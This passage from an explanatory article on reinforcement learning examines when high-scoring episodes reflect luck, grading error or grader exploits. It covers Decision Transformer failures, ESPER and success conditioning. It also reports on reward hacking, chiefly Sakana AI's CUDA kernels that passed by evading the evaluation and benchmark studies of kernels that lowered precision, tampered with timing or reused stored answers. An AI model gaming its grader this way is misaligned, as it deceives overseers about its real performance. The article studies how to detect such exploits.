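Sakib also tried giving all eight rollouts in a training group the same schedule, so that the learner would compare attempts made under equal conditions. After training, success under tool failures averaged 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for separate schedules. The method still missed Sakib's preregistered target for the whole learning curve, because one of the three pairs of runs showed no gain. More than half of the groups with shared schedules had identical rewards and so provided no learning signal, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate schedules, since one harsh schedule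 can make every attempt fail.

### Imitating the winners

The clearest experiments on luck test the *Decision Transformer* and similar methods, which train a network on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The network learns to predict each action from the current situation and the return that followed. An operator then asks for a high return, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded one in the recordings.

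*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested this approach on a gambling task with three actions. One action always returned 1, and the other two were gambles. One gamble returned 1 half the time, but its losses brought its average down to −2.5. The recorded data contained each action equally often, so a third of the episodes that returned 1 came from this gamble. A network that imitates those episodes takes this gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average (1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3). More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

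"You Can't Count on Luck: Why Decision Transformers and RvS Fail in Stochastic Environments" (Paster et al., 2022) proves that imitating episodes with a given outcome reliably reproduces it only if the environment behaves the same way in those episodes as it does in general. For example, if a gamble always paid off in the episodes that returned 1, a network trained to imitate those episodes learns to act as if the gamble will always pay off.

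To remove the effect of luck, ESPER replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts episodes into clusters, and a second is trained to predict what the environment will do next, with the cluster as one of its inputs. The first network learns to form clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's behavior. The clusters therefore group episodes by what the agent did, not by whether it was lucky. In the example of the losing bet, one cluster would contain the episodes with a bet, averaging −0.40, and another would contain the episodes without one, averaging 0.

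The other two tasks were Connect Four and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games came from a policy that always played there. In 2048, the agent earned 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table shows the best average return for each method, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the average return of each action and deliberately keeps its estimates low for actions that are rare in the data.

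| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports conflicting results for the Decision Transformer on Connect Four. Its text gives an average return of at most 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games, but the paper also gives a higher figure. ESPER did better than both figures, while CQL beat the Decision Transformer only if the lower one is correct. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

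ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings. It also needs several similar episodes to average, so it cannot determine whether a new strategy that has succeeded only once was lucky. Paster and colleagues add that most standard benchmarks, including Atari games, are nearly deterministic, which had hidden the problem of learning from luck.

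### How high to set the pass mark

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that imitating successes can be safe even when luck plays a part. Imitating successes multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the results to sum to one. Russo proved that this never lowers the success rate. Graded returns must first be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that each can be treated as the probability that its episode counts as a success.

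For the losing bet, rescaling the returns into probabilities of success gives 0 for a loss, 1/60 for not betting and 1 for a win. Betting then succeeds 1% of the time, and not betting succeeds 1.7% of the time. If the learner starts by betting half the time, one round of imitating its successes lowers that to 37.5%. If it instead counts every original return above 0 as a success, only wins count, and after one round it bets every time.

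A higher pass mark can also help, but one set too high can favor volatile actions. In Russo's example with 100 actions, one action has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards near 0 or 1. With a pass mark of 0.9, the best action passes 58% of the time and a typical volatile one 20%, so imitation quickly favors the best action. With a pass mark of 0.99, the best action passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6.4%, so one round of imitation lowers the best action's probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

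The safe version can be very slow. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and are equally likely to be chosen at first, one round raises the probability of choosing the better one only from 50% to 50.5%.

Luck of this kind matters less when a language model only writes text. Each token is added to the text before it, and the same tokens always produce the same answer, so the only randomness is in the model's own sampling. Russo notes that in this case luck doesn't make imitating successful answers any worse. But a model that uses unreliable tools has the same problem as the gambler, and a grader can misjudge any model's answer.

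### A hundredfold speed-up that did not exist

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write GPU kernels. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. The system kept a record of the fastest kernels and combined them into new ones, which selects for high scores much as training does, although the models themselves were not trained.

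Outside users soon found that some of these gains were false. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the code. Two benchmark runs had already given very different results, which should have been a warning. Import AI (2025) describes how another user read the kernels and found that a flaw in the evaluation program let some of them pass without doing the required work.

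Sakana AI apologised, made its tests and timing more robust and said it would revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results showed a real speedup closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% speedup means running twice as fast.

Later that year, the company's researchers published a fuller account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they removed tasks with known weaknesses, such as outputs that hardly depended on the input, the average fell to 1.49 times, a loss of more than three-quarters of the apparent gain. Some kernels on the flawed tasks had shown false speed-ups of 50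 to 120 times.

In one reported example, the model's kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference program and appears to do the calculation correctly. The reference was slow because it did not use an obvious shortcut. Another grader would confirm both the answer and the time, so the score is accurate, but it is weak evidence of the model's skill at writing kernels.

Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, which tests kernels on several input sizes and starting conditions and times them in more than one way.

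### The rarer the success, the likelier the mistake

Even a small error rate matters when real successes are scarce. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves 50% of problems, only about 1% of the accepted answers are false. If it solves 1%, about half are false, and if it solves one in a thousand, about 91% are. GRPO gives a lone accepted answer in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, whether or not it is correct. The best reason to discount a rare success is that GRPO amplifies lone successes in just the cases where most of them may be false.

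Several groups have measured how often models exploit graders. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 (14.5%) of the kernels that an AI agent submitted. The most common fault, in 259 of them, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Others interfered with the timing or reused stored answers. Liu and colleagues found exploits in about 10% of the kernels that an earlier published model wrote for KernelBench's first level. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that on GSO, a benchmark where models speed up real software, up to 30% of a model's attempts exploited the grader in ways the correctness tests missed.

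Random errors may do less damage than these exploits. In a second experiment, Sakib used a grader that marked 10% of correct results as failures. When all eight attempts in a group were correct, the grader scored them differently 56% of the time. If it failed only one of them, that attempt received an advantage of −2.47. The trained models still succeeded on 88.0% of test tasks, compared with 89.9% for models trained with an accurate grader. But the faulty grader never accepted a wrong result, so the experiment does not measure the harm from false successes.

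An exploit is worse than a lucky success because the learner can repeat it. Each reward makes the exploit more likely, and averaging over more episodes only confirms that it earns reward. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found that once an agent had exploited the grader in one attempt, its later attempts tended to inherit the exploit.

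### Three tests

Repeating an episode, grading it again and inspecting it give different results for each explanation.

| Explanation | Repeat under new random conditions | Grade again independently | Inspect the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable skill | Usually high | High | Sound work |
| Luck in the world | Usually low | High | Success depended on a chance event |
| Random grading error | Usually low | Usually low | Work does not deserve the score |
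| Flaw in the grader | High | Low, unless both graders share the flaw | Exploit visible to a careful reader |

Repetition requires extra episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but hard to run on a physical robot. Sakib's measurement took 64 runs per task. The new average has to exclude the original success, because the experimenter picked it for being high. A few repeats are enough to identify a dependable skill, since a strategy that works half the time would fail ten times in a row in only about one in a thousand tests. They aren't enough to distinguish a good long shot from a bad one, because ten more tries at either bet would produce no win 90% of the time.

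Rerunning the policy is usually a better test of whether a success was luck than replaying its recorded actions. *DSLE* (2026), which describes a learning environment based on the video game Dark Souls, replayed the same actions ten times from one saved state in a boss fight. The runs diverged by step 12 and ended after 134 to 200 steps. Recorded actions could fail there even if a policy that reacts to the opponent would win again. Go-Explore's practice phase deals with this by training a policy to repeat the success under random disturbances. Neither form of repetition exposes a flaw in the grader, because an exploit of that flaw works every time.

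**Re-grading** can take little time if the learner does it only for extreme scores. Lange and colleagues say that compiling a kernel to check it takes a minute or more. A TTT-Discover run generates 25,600 programs. At a minute each, checking them all one after another would take almost 18 days, while checking only the best program from each of the run's 50 steps would take less than an hour.

If real successes occur once in a thousand attempts and a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Requiring approval from a second grader with the same error rate cuts that share to 9% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 91% if a shared flaw makes both accept the same wrong answers. The second grader should therefore use different inputs and timing code, and preferably have a different author. Re-grading also cannot detect luck in the outcome itself,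 such as a winning bet that paid 60, because the payout was real.

A physical limit can serve as a second grader. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* estimates the shortest time the hardware could take for each calculation, and rejects any kernel that appears to beat that time by more than 10%. This check would catch an impossible hundredfold speed-up but could miss a false twofold one that stays within the limit.

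Inspection can find flaws that nobody thought to test for, as it did with the AI CUDA Engineer. It takes an expert's time, so researchers increasingly give the job to language models. The three reviewing models that Lange and colleagues tuned to find faulty kernels were right 73% to 82% of the time, on sets of only 30 kernels each. A reviewer that was right 80% of the time on good and bad kernels alike would reject a fifth of the real improvements, so its rejections are better used to prompt a second check than to set the reward to zero. Inspection can also miss luck, because a reader who doesn't know the odds of a winning bet may see nothing wrong with it.

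Inspecting the grader once before training is not enough. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that its researchers could not anticipate the exploits and found them only during training. A learner with a replay memory could store an extreme success there without training on it until it has been checked. This would delay learning from a real discovery but keep a false one out of the updates.
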